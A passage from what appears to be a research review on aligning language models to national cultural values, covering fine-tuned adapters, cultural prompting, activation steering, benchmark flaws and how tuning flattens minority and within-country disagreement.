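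DPO caused some of the loss of differences. When Agarwal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers instead, the adapters kept 23% of the differences after one pass through the data and 30% after two. SFT is therefore the better first choice for a developer who wants a distinctly Japanese or Brazilian model.

### What people in three countries thought

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. Participants picked the answer they considered more typical of values commonly held in their country. The figures are the estimated probability that a person picked the PLURAL model's answer, where 50% means no preference.

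| PLURAL adapter against | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Community Alignment adapter | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

Both Brazilian results and the overall result against Community Alignment could be chance.

For each comparison, the researchers used only the 36 dilemmas on which GPT-5 Mini's scores for the two models differed most. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can see the difference, but the preference would probably be weaker on a typical dilemma. Most of the Indian and Brazilian participants were men under 40.

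An answer can be typical of a country without being the one its people want. One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society stresses harmony but that they cared more about individual expression. The survey asked participants which answer matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues left those results out because they considered the sample too small.

### What a prompt achieves without training

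Cultural prompting needs no data and works on models whose weights are secret. Tao and colleagues tested it on five GPT models by telling each one to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. With the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of the 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results on the Inglehart-Welzel map fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

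The averages obscure large errors for some countries. Naming Jordan reduced GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland increased it from 0.20 to 2.43, because GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finland's and the prompt moved them away. Switzerland and Luxembourg also got worse, so a country prompt can make the match worse for countries near a model's default.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three ways of naming a country in a prompt, using 101 WVS questions and 13 countries. The table shows how much closer each one brought a model's answers to those of the country's public, compared with a plain question in English. A negative number means the answers moved further away. The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37.

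| Model | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and just stating the user's country helped little. The gains look small compared with the map results, partly because the models gave only one answer per question here.

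Prompts helped most with religion, where differences between countries are large and well known. They helped least, and sometimes hurt, on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. They helped little or not at all for Britain, Canada and the United States, which again suggests that models exaggerate when a prompt names a country close to their default.

### Better prompts

A developer can also use software to search for the prompt wording. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, used DSPy, a toolkit for optimising prompts. One model proposes instructions, and the target model answers the ten map questions with each instruction for a set of training countries. The program keeps the instructions that bring the answers closest to the survey results. The researchers then tested the winning instruction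 on countries not used in the search.

The table shows average distances on the same scale as Tao and colleagues' map. The last column is for the best of the four search set-ups, the one that used GPT-OSS-120B to propose the instructions.

| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of X" | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
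| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt did better than the simple prompt for four of the five models, and for Llama 4 it more than halved the distance that remained after simple prompting. For Llama 3.3, the simple prompt did better than any of the optimised ones. Results were usually worse when a very small model proposed the instructions.

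The test used new countries but the same ten questions as the search. An instruction that works for those questions may not change how the model responds to a request for advice. PLURAL passed a harder test in this respect, because GLOBE's questions and respondents both differ from those of the IVS.

Survey answers can also go in the prompt. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) put five WVS statements, each completed with a country's majority answer, before a new one. For American values in English, this improved Llama3-8B's answers on 73% of the 117 statements where it had not always matched the majority. It worked best when the five examples shared words with the new statement, so the model may have been copying an answer from "friends are important" to "family is important" rather than inferring the country's values.

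### Tuned, regional and general models together

Yao and colleagues compared culturally fine-tuned, general and regional models with the same group of people. For their Re3Culture dataset, released in October 2026, 924 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in two values questionnaires, and most also answered open-ended questions about concrete situations. The researchers used SFT to train 22 adapters on Qwen3.5-27B, one for each available pairing of a country with one of six existing datasets, including the WVS, GlobalOpinionQA and CultureLLM. They also tested nine general models, such as GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-v4-pro, and five regional models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

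On the main questionnaire, which measures ten basic values such as security, tradition and self-direction, telling a model to answer from the culture's perspective improved all three kinds of model. The instruction should have added little if fine-tuning had already taught the adapters a culture's values. But each adapter had learned from only 222 to 2,060 examples, and for the two survey datasets the researchers had kept only each country's most common answer. The result is stronger evidence against small, simple training sets than against a dataset like PLURAL.

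Even with the instruction, models of every kind were much further from the full group of participants than random subsets of that group were. This is a demanding standard, because the subsets are part of the group they are compared with. Prompting also helped less reliably on the open-ended questions than on the questionnaires, and did not consistently bring the models' priorities closer to those of the participants.

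Wedgwood and colleagues also found no clear advantage for regional models. They tested Jais-2-8B on Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B on Russian and Airavata on Hindi, and none predicted its home public's answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did.

### When training adds something

Nobody has yet tested a PLURAL adapter against an optimised prompt, or even "answer as if you are from Brazil". The evidence shows only that training beat a mild prompt on a small model. A developer should therefore try several prompts first, since they cost almost nothing and take minutes to change.

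Training is more promising where a model lacks the knowledge that a prompt would draw on. A developer can test for this by asking the model to predict local survey answers. If it predicts them well, a prompt may be enough to get it to use the information it already has. If it predicts them badly, it needs new information on the relevant topics. PLURAL, for example, would not help with a model's poor grasp of whether people think elections are fair, because it excludes such questions.

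Training also suits an assistant better than the prompts that do best on surveys. Those prompts ask the model to predict how someone from Jordan would answer, or to answer as a Jordanian character, and neither helps a woman who wants advice about her marriage. It would be more natural to tell an assistant that the user comes from Jordan, but prompts of that kind had little effect in experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues. An adapter changes the advice without making the model play a character.

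An adapter helps users who never mention their country only if the system's operator knows where they are from. A national health service can load one adapter for everybody, though it could also put the country in the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. The operator of a worldwide chatbot would have to guess from language or location, and would often be wrong about migrants and about speakers of English, Spanish or Arabic. A joint model such as CultureLLM-One also needs some indication of the user's country.

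The similarity of the PLURAL adapters could be an advantage when a user's country is unknown. If roughly the same shift brings a model closer to India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a developer could train one adapter on answers from all five countries and use it as the default. This adapter would probably move the model further from Finland and the Netherlands, which the model already matches well.

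## Does the training change values or only answers?

An adapter that brings a model's survey answers closer to those of Brazilians may have changed how the model weighs family, work and authority in general, or it may only have taught the model which options to pick on questions that resemble the survey. Users would notice the difference, because they ask for advice far more often than for survey answers.

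### What would count as a changed value

It makes sense to say that training changed a model's values if the new leaning shows up well beyond the examples that taught it. The same leaning should appear:

- when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or asks for free text instead of a choice
- in other languages
- on topics that the training examples did not cover
- in practical decisions, such as which job applicant to recommend
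- without a cue in the prompt about which culture to represent
- after further training for other purposes

A value in this sense is a broad and lasting tendency, which a model can have without believing or feeling anything. People would not pass every check for such a tendency either, so the standard is a matter of degree.

Some researchers doubt that models have values at all. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, hold that language models do not inherently have human values, though their outputs may show knowledge of values and some ability to reason with them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that a model's answers are largely a product of how the researcher asks.

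Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on survey answers that favour obedience in children. If training changed a broad tendency, the model should also give more weight to parents' wishes when a Hindi speaker asks about taking a job abroad. If training changed only a pattern of answers, the effect should weaken as questions look less like the survey, and it might disappear when someone reorders the options. Survey scores should improve in either case, so better scores can't show which change occurred.

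### How stable are the measurements?

A test can detect a change in a model's values only if it gives roughly the same result when the model hasn't changed. Khan and colleagues checked for this consistency with five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers first asked the models 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions in several formats. They listed the options from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up, and asked for either the option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the comparison was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so the effect of reversing a list could look like a difference between countries.

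They also tested the models on a practical task, judging cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote the letters in pairs of opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The researchers then varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the rating scale had, whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and whether it had to explain its judgment first. Each variation significantly changed the ratings on three to five of the six dimensions. Not all of these changes are trivial, and people also judge things differently side by side than one at a time. But if a model prefers collectivist letters only when it rates them without explanation, it has little collectivist leaning.

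The second experiment tested whether a match on a few issues predicts a match on others. The models answered Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. When they regrouped them using only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the originals little better than chance. But the same was true of real people's answers, so the result is stronger evidence against short tests, such as a map based on ten questions, than against the idea that models have values.

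In the third test, the researchers prompted the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a standard instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt that software had optimised on half the questions, the ratio was 1.9. Some of this distance is probably unavoidable when a model gives a single answer per question. A country prompt can bring a model's answers closer to those of the country's people, as it did in Tao and colleagues' experiment, but still leave them much further away than a neighbouring country's answers would be.

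Khan and colleagues also showed how one design choice can make a model appear to hold a value. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to choose between them. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. Without the midpoint, the preferences returned. This shows that researchers should not infer a deep bias from forced choices alone. GPT-4o may still have a leaning, since a model could give the polite answer when one is available and still favour some countries when it has to act.

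Given these results, a developer making claims about fine-tuning should at least measure the model in several formats before and after training, and should not read much into a shift smaller than the differences between formats.

### Rankings that hold while scores move

Didenko and colleagues accept that models' scores change and test whether the models stay in the same order. Their GYROval benchmark has 224 dilemmas on versions of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. The dilemmas cover seven topics and put the model in one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, or judging what someone else did. The researchers ranked 20 models separately under each condition, but used only 11 models to test language and temperature. They then measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

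| What changed | Obedient to emancipative | Sacred to secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.97, maximum 1 | 0.99, maximum 1 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 0.90, maximum 1 | 0.79, maximum 1 |
| Topic | 0.59, maximum 0.69 | 0.41, maximum 0.44 |
| Role | 0.65, maximum 0.80 | 0.35, maximum 0.56 |

The maximum is the expected result for perfectly stable models. It is below 1 for topic and role because each topic and role has its own small set of dilemmas.

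Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while the Russian model T-lite moved from 19th place to 4th on one axis between roles. Large differences between models therefore seem to be real, but small ones are not worth interpreting. On average, the models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging other people and 57% when acting as an agent. A cultural adapter that shifts a model by 10 percentage points could therefore have less effect than a change of role.

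GYROval addresses only part of Khan and colleagues' criticism. Didenko and colleagues used one prompt template and one order of options, so they did not test the changes in wording and format that caused the most problems. The emancipative or secular option also came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where a word-based check could identify it, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look consistently secular. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the records do not include its size or results.

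### A label that the prompt cannot support

Even a stable score can measure the wrong thing. Rao and colleagues built NormAd by having GPT-4 models write about 2,600 short stories on etiquette in 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work on customs. The model being tested must judge whether a character's action was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. It sees either the relevant rule, or the country and an abstract value, or only the country. When shown the rule, two human judges got 95.6% right, while the best models of 2024 got less than 82%.

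Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined NormAd's third answer, "neither". It means that the rule paired with a story has nothing to do with the story, although it sounds like a label for ambiguous behaviour. In one case, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. Someone who sees the rule can tell that it does not apply, but someone who sees only the word "Peru" would sensibly say that thanking a host is acceptable, which the answer key marks as wrong.

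Neutral stories, for which the correct label is "neither", make up 30% of the NormAd test. Across seven models, the share of these stories labelled correctly fell from 47% when the models saw the rule to 5% when they saw only the country. With only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of the neutral stories right but scored 65% overall, so it was right on about 94% of the others. The test still detects missing knowledge, because the models also became worse at telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour without the rule. But a fine-tuned model could gain many points on NormAd just by answering "neither" more often.

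### Do survey-trained adapters learn their own culture?

An adapter that has learned Korean values should do better on Korean material than an adapter trained on Turkish answers. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for ten cultures in *From Surveys to Narratives*. They trained a LoRA adapter for each culture, using the CultureLLM recipe of reworded WVS questions, and tested every adapter on every culture's material, 68,607 texts in which a model had to spot offensive language and similar content.

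Training on survey data raised the average score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100. The share of unusable replies also fell, from 20% to 15%, and Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the data mainly taught the model to follow instructions. They did not rescore the usable replies separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having fewer unusable ones. In the version Meta had already fine-tuned as an assistant, unusable replies halved to 11%, but the average score fell from 30.0 to 28.0 because the usable replies became less accurate.

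To measure whether adapters stay distinct, they defined a score called C-DIST:

C-DIST = average over all cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter / best score of any adapter on that culture's test)

Suppose there are only two cultures:

| | Korean test | Turkish test |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 40 | 45 |
| Turkish adapter | 50 | 60 |

On the Korean test, the Korean adapter scores 40 and the Turkish adapter has the best score, 50, so the ratio is 0.8. On the Turkish test, the Turkish adapter has the best score, so the ratio is 1. C-DIST is the average of the two ratios, 0.9, even though the Turkish adapter scores highest on both tests.

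With only the survey data, the fine-tuned Llama had a C-DIST of 0.76. The adapters had not each learned one culture's sense of what is offensive. The Spanish adapter, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, was best on eight of the ten tests. Only the Spanish and Chinese adapters were best on tests in their own language, and the Arabic adapter scored 42% as high as the Spanish one on Arabic texts.

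Adding NormAd's etiquette stories to the training data raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 for Google's Gemma, and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Alibaba's Qwen. Llama's task performance also improved a lot, while that of the other two barely changed. The stories probably helped because they show how a norm applies, for example between a guest and a host, which survey answers don't. Adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama back down to its survey-only score of 0.76 and left Gemma and Qwen below theirs.

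A high C-DIST score is only weak evidence of success. If all ten adapters were identical, each would tie for best on its own test and C-DIST would be a perfect 1. Qwen's 0.94 could therefore mean that its adapters had learned ten cultures or that they had hardly learned anything. A low score is still good evidence of failure.

The adapters also changed results that have nothing to do with culture. On a test of factual knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics, the base Llama scored 35 without an adapter and between 20 (Turkish) and 49 (Bengali) with the ten survey adapters. Training only on NormAd reduced Gemma's score to 8, mostly because 83% of its replies were unusable. Survey answers about family and religion cannot teach or erase that much factual knowledge, so the training must have disturbed how these small models respond to questions of any kind. A change in their answers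 about values may have the same cause.

### Does a leaning spread to new topics?

Stronger evidence of a broad change comes from training models in one direction at a time. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas based on Hofstede's six dimensions. Each dilemma had two options, one for each pole of a dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model towards each pole separately, in twelve runs per model. None of the training questions were about work or family.

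With SFT, the models chose the trained pole on nearly all the test questions early in the first pass through the data, even though the prompt did not mention any perspective. The shift was about as strong on work and family as on the topics in the training set. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple choice. Memorising answers would not produce this transfer. PLURAL's adapters also transferred from survey-based advice to leadership dilemmas, but much less strongly.

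The same experiment also produced evidence for the opposing view. As training went on, the models got worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other pole, and they usually could no longer identify which option expressed it. People who come to value independence can normally still tell which advice puts the family first. A model that picks the individualist option whatever the question asks has partly learned a habit. Some partly trained models could still argue for the other pole in free text after they had stopped choosing it in multiple choice, which also suggests that the habit was at first tied to the multiple-choice format. With more training, the free-text arguments weakened too.

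Training therefore seems to have changed both a broad tendency and a narrow habit. But Dierking and colleagues trained towards extremes and did not compare the results with the values of any real population. A country's values are mixed, and it is harder to teach a model to be, for example, moderately collectivist at work and strongly collectivist at home than to push it towards one extreme.

### Moving a value inside the model

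Researchers can also look for something deeper than answers by changing a model's internal activity and seeing which answers change together. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) did this with three small open models. They turned the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They measured the probability the model assigned to each option instead of reading its written answer.

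The dilemmas avoided some problems with direct questions. Llama refused to answer direct questions up to 30% of the time, and 40% of Qwen's answers to them were in the middle of the scale. The dilemmas also placed all three models further towards secular and self-expression values than the direct questions did, so a model's place on the map depends partly on the method. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both kinds of question, their answers to the two kinds were significantly related for only six of the ten items.

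To steer a model, the researchers ran it on each training dilemma twice, once with the secular option attached and once with the traditional one. They recorded the numbers that a layer of the network computed each time, called its activations, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction, v, which they added to the activations while the model was answering new dilemmas:

new activations = old activations + α × v

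The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards traditional values. The model's weights do not change.

Steering worked in both directions, but moving a model along one axis of the map also moved it along the other. Dang and colleagues divide the unintended movement by the intended movement. A ratio of 0 would mean that the axes are independent, and the three models had ratios of 0.72 to 0.81. Adding a detailed country prompt to steering reduced Llama's ratio to 0.53 and helped the other two less. With this method, a developer would find it difficult to make a model more secular without also making it put more weight on self-expression.

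The two axes are also correlated in people, at 0.47 across countries, so Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror a real social pattern. If both axes had the same spread, that correlation would predict a ratio of about 0.47, so the link may be tighter in the models than in people. The models may represent something closer to a single progressive-conservative axis than to two separate ones.

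Changing the model's internal state along one direction shifted its answers to hundreds of dilemmas that the researchers had not used to find that direction. This is hard to explain if each answer is a separate pattern. Didenko and colleagues found something similar in four small models, where inserting such a direction reversed between 50% and 100% of the choices. But neither experiment involved cultural fine-tuning, so an adapter may change answers in a different, shallower way.

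### From chosen answers to advice and action

Models pick the culturally expected option more often than they recommend it in their own words. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, wrote 9,261 scenarios from the Cultural Atlas. When the prompt named the country, three open models chose the documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time, but their free-form advice matched it only 58% to 75% of the time. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how often users get culturally expected advice.

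A false statement in the prompt could also override the models' knowledge of customs. In Indonesia, for instance, people generally do not open a present in front of the giver. When the prompt claimed the opposite of a country's custom, the share of advice that matched the real custom fell to between 16% and 43%. The models still had the knowledge. When the researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from using the false statement during processing, their advice was about as good as without it. SFT on examples with false claims raised the share of matching advice under such claims to between 85% and 93%, even for countries missing from the training data. These are customs rather than values, but a culturally tuned assistant will also encounter users and web pages that wrongly describe the culture it was tuned for.

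Stated values also predict choices poorly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten leading models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in realistic dilemmas. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people, so a weak link is not unique to models and does not prove that they have no values. According to Didenko and colleagues, a 2026 study called STONIC found almost no relation (0.04) between open models' questionnaire answers and how they completed described situations.

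The gap between a model's stated values and its actions varies by value. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 56 values in twelve countries and found mostly small differences. Some of the clearest were on being independent and choosing one's own goals, which are central to the contrast between individualist and collectivist societies. Survey-based training may therefore be least reliable for the values that developers most want to change.

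The studies that compared stated values with choices tested models without cultural tuning, so they show only that a model's survey answers may not be linked to its actions. To find out whether an adapter changes actions, a developer would have to give the tuned model real tasks, such as shortlisting applicants or arranging care for an elderly parent.

### Does cultural tuning survive later training?

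No one seems to have published an experiment that tunes a model to a country's values, puts it through ordinary assistant training and then measures its values again. In the nearest test, Dierking and colleagues gave their one-sided models further training on recognising which option matched which perspective. The models regained much of their ability to follow the other perspective but mostly kept their new default leaning. This second round of training was narrow, however, and its examples did not favour either side.

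Bhatia and colleagues saw stances shift early in SFT on ordinary instruction data, so a general-purpose SFT round would probably do more damage. The original tuning might still have some effect afterwards, as the reversed party leanings did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) argues that preference optimization blocks culturally sensitive output without removing the information behind it. In the models it examined, activations in the early layers carried a weak signal of how countries differ, and in the late layers that signal was reversed. But all of these models had already undergone preference optimization, and without a comparison with their base models, the analysis cannot show that preference optimization caused the reversal.

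### How far each criterion is met

| The new leaning appears... | Verdict |
|---|---|
| in other wordings and formats | Partly. It spreads from multiple choice to free text, but sensitivity to wording is high and rarely measured after tuning. |
| in other languages | Untested for PLURAL and for one-sided training. Only untuned models have kept their order across two languages. |
| on untrained topics | Yes for training towards one pole. Weak for the values of a particular country. |
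| in practical decisions | Untested beyond written dilemmas. |
| without a cue | Yes in controlled experiments, including PLURAL's, though mostly with small models. |
| after further training | Untested with a general-purpose round. |

Training can therefore change more than a model's answers to familiar questions. The strong claim that models have only isolated patterns of answers does not fit the evidence. The evidence that an adapter has given a model a particular country's values is much weaker. Developers who train on survey answers should claim only that their model's answers moved closer to the target population's on the tests they ran.

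One experiment could fill most of the gaps. Researchers would train adapters for several countries, along with a control adapter trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled. They would test every adapter against every country, in English and in the local language, with reworded dilemmas and practical tasks on topics missing from the training data. They would then give all the adapted models the same general-purpose supervised fine-tuning and repeat the tests. If the Brazilian adapter still matched Brazilians better than the others did, and the control adapter showed no such advantage, it would be fair to say the training had changed the model's values.

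## What happens to minorities when a model is matched to a country?

Suppose that 60% of a country's adults think an ageing parent should live with the family and 40% prefer a care home. A researcher has a model predict each person's answer and counts how often it is right. A model that always gives the majority answer is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the two answers in their true proportions does worse, because it matches each member of the majority with a probability of only 0.6 and each member of the minority with a probability of 0.4:

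0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

| | Always the majority answer | Answers in true proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the whole population | 60% | 52% |
| Right for people in the majority | 100% | 60% |
| Right for people in the minority | 0% | 40% |
| Wasserstein distance from the population's answers | 0.4 | 0 |

A developer who picks the more accurate model therefore picks the one that never gives the minority's answer. The Wasserstein distance ranks the two models in the opposite order. On longer scales, such as 1 to 10, many studies give partial credit for near misses. The best single answer is then the median, so a model can score well by giving everybody a moderate answer.

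Flattening is the loss of differences between or within groups when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. In most experiments, fine-tuning on survey answers has brought models closer to a country's typical answer but removed much of the disagreement around it.

### How training can magnify a majority

Preference optimization can exaggerate a majority even when the data represent the minority fairly. Suppose people compare the same two replies, and 60% prefer the one about living with the family. The DPO loss is smallest when the model's odds of writing that reply rather than the other are:

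odds after training = odds before training × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that was equally likely to write either reply would end up writing the majority's reply 98% of the time. Training normally stops before the loss reaches its minimum, but every step moves the model toward that 98%.

The loss in SFT has a different minimum. A model trained on 60 examples of one answer and 40 of the other minimizes its loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The minority's answer can still disappear from the output, because many researchers and operators use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable answer. Some developers also remove the minority's answers before training. CultureLLM, for example, learned only each culture's average answer.

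Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured what SFT does to the variety of a model's answers. They fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion weights on WVS answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then prompted the models to answer the same 31 questions in the role of other respondents from those countries, giving each person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

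The alignment score measures how similar a model's answers are to those of the people it imitates. The diversity score measures how much its answers differ when it imitates two people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100. Training raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but lowered diversity from between 17 and 32 to below 11. Real people score 37.9 for diversity. People gave an average of 3.6 different answers per question, while the models gave 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards.

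The diversity score compares people from different countries, so it does not directly measure disagreement within one, but it does give an upper limit. Two people from the same country cannot differ by more than the sum of their differences from the same foreigner, so the average difference between people from the same country is at most twice the diversity score. For the models trained on all 14 countries, this average is at most 20, and probably much less.

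Zhang, Xu and Zhang say the models anchor on majority opinion, but this explains only part of their results. After training on all 14 countries, the models gave the most common human answer 48% to 58% of the time, up from 39% to 42%. A model that always copied the majority would have scored 100%. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Answering "somewhat" would have scored better, even with partial credit for near misses. The models had often settled on a single answer that was not the majority's, which serves neither the majority nor minorities.

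### Is the collapse built into the network?

*Aligned but Flattened* proposes that the cause is a "low-rank simplicity bias". Neural networks tend to learn solutions that vary along only a few independent directions, and fine-tuning may leave too few of these to keep many cultures distinct. To test this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons on a model's original list remained on it after training, and most models had less than half as many newly active neurons as original ones.

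This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The number of active neurons is not the same as the number of independent directions. Causation might also run the other way, with the model using fewer neurons because it gives everybody the same answer. The researchers say that the analysis is not a rigorous causal test.

The study also used greedy decoding throughout, which suggests a simpler explanation. The models might have learned that opinion splits 60 to 40 and still given the more probable answer every time. Sampling answers at random would show whether they had learned the split, but the study did not do this.

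### How much disagreement survives within a country

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did try random sampling, on other models, and also measured the spread of answers within each country. The test had 10,000 pairs of a respondent and a question, from 12 countries and six WVS questions that were not used for training. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion, trust in others and rough position on both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. For every country and question, Ziaei calculated:

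dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of the human answers

A value of 1 means that the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and 0 means that everyone gets the same answer.

Ziaei tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, to find out where the spread disappears. The last row of the table shows the DPO version after further DPO training on WVS answers. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Distance is the Wasserstein distance, measured in steps on the answer scale.

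| Model | Accuracy | Distance from human answers | Retention, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
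| Tulu 3 (DPO) tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Ordinary assistant training halved the spread of the model's answers before any tuning on a survey, but barely improved accuracy. Some of the drop in spread may come from the prompt, because the pretrained model received plain text to complete and the others received a chat. The pretrained model's answers also varied more than people's do, and its average error was the largest of the five.

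Survey tuning produced the most accurate of the 16 models in the study, but that model's answers had only half the spread of human answers. Its accuracy was also modest, and worse than that of a rule that ignores individuals. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%, and always giving each country's most common answer would score 63.2%, although the country rule uses the test answers themselves.

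Survey tuning also reduced the distance to the human answers, from 0.69 to 0.55, while the spread of the model's answers shrank. For example, if a public's answers centre on 7 and a model's on 3, moving all the model's answers to 7 reduces the distance, even though those answers are now identical. A developer who tracked only the distance would see an improvement and miss the loss of disagreement.

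### Why Nigeria lost the most

The most accurate model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in people's answers in the Western countries, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Ziaei suggests that the three African countries are rarer in the training data but did not measure this. The gap depends on the model, since the pretrained Llama had none and Qwen 3.5 9B's was never more than 0.08.

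The choice of questions may explain some of it. One was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where fieldworkers asked the question. The average human answer was 2.2 in Nigeria and 3.4 in Kenya. Missing the higher answers is an error in a simulated survey, though few people would want an assistant to say that wife-beating can be justified.

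Ziaei also estimated the spread in a model's answers if it were given only the 60-word description and predicted the average answer of people who fit it, which was about 0.31 across all countries. The tuned model's spread was well above this in the Western countries and below it in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so Ziaei concludes that the model did not use differences that the descriptions reveal. That does not quite follow, because a model trained for accuracy gives the most likely answer rather than the average one. If 55% of one group and 90% of another say "never", the model would answer "never" for both groups even if it had learned the difference between them.

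### Which compatriots do models already match best?

Models start out closer to some people in a country than to others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, Ghent University, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times in English, without telling it whose view to take, and used its most frequent answer. They then scored how similar each model's answers were to each respondent's, from 0 to 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

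The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and no religion. People most comfortable with their household income scored 0.039 higher than those struggling most. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, who scored lowest of any social group in the study. The researchers suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain some of the religious gap. The difference between Sweden and Bulgaria, the countries with the highest and lowest scores, was larger, at 0.090.

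Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as education, occupation and religion, raised this to between 28% and 43%. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country the same social mix, the differences between countries hardly changed. Nationality and social position therefore both matter, but most of the variation between individuals comes from neither. On 21 questions about personal values, country mattered much less for most of the models.

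The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the two that tended to answer at the midpoint of the scale. Some of their advantage may therefore come from partial credit rather than closeness to European opinion.

None of these models had been tuned to a country. Tuning one towards the average Bulgarian would probably reduce the largest gap in the study, but the results do not show which Bulgarians would benefit.

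### One group's gain can be another's loss

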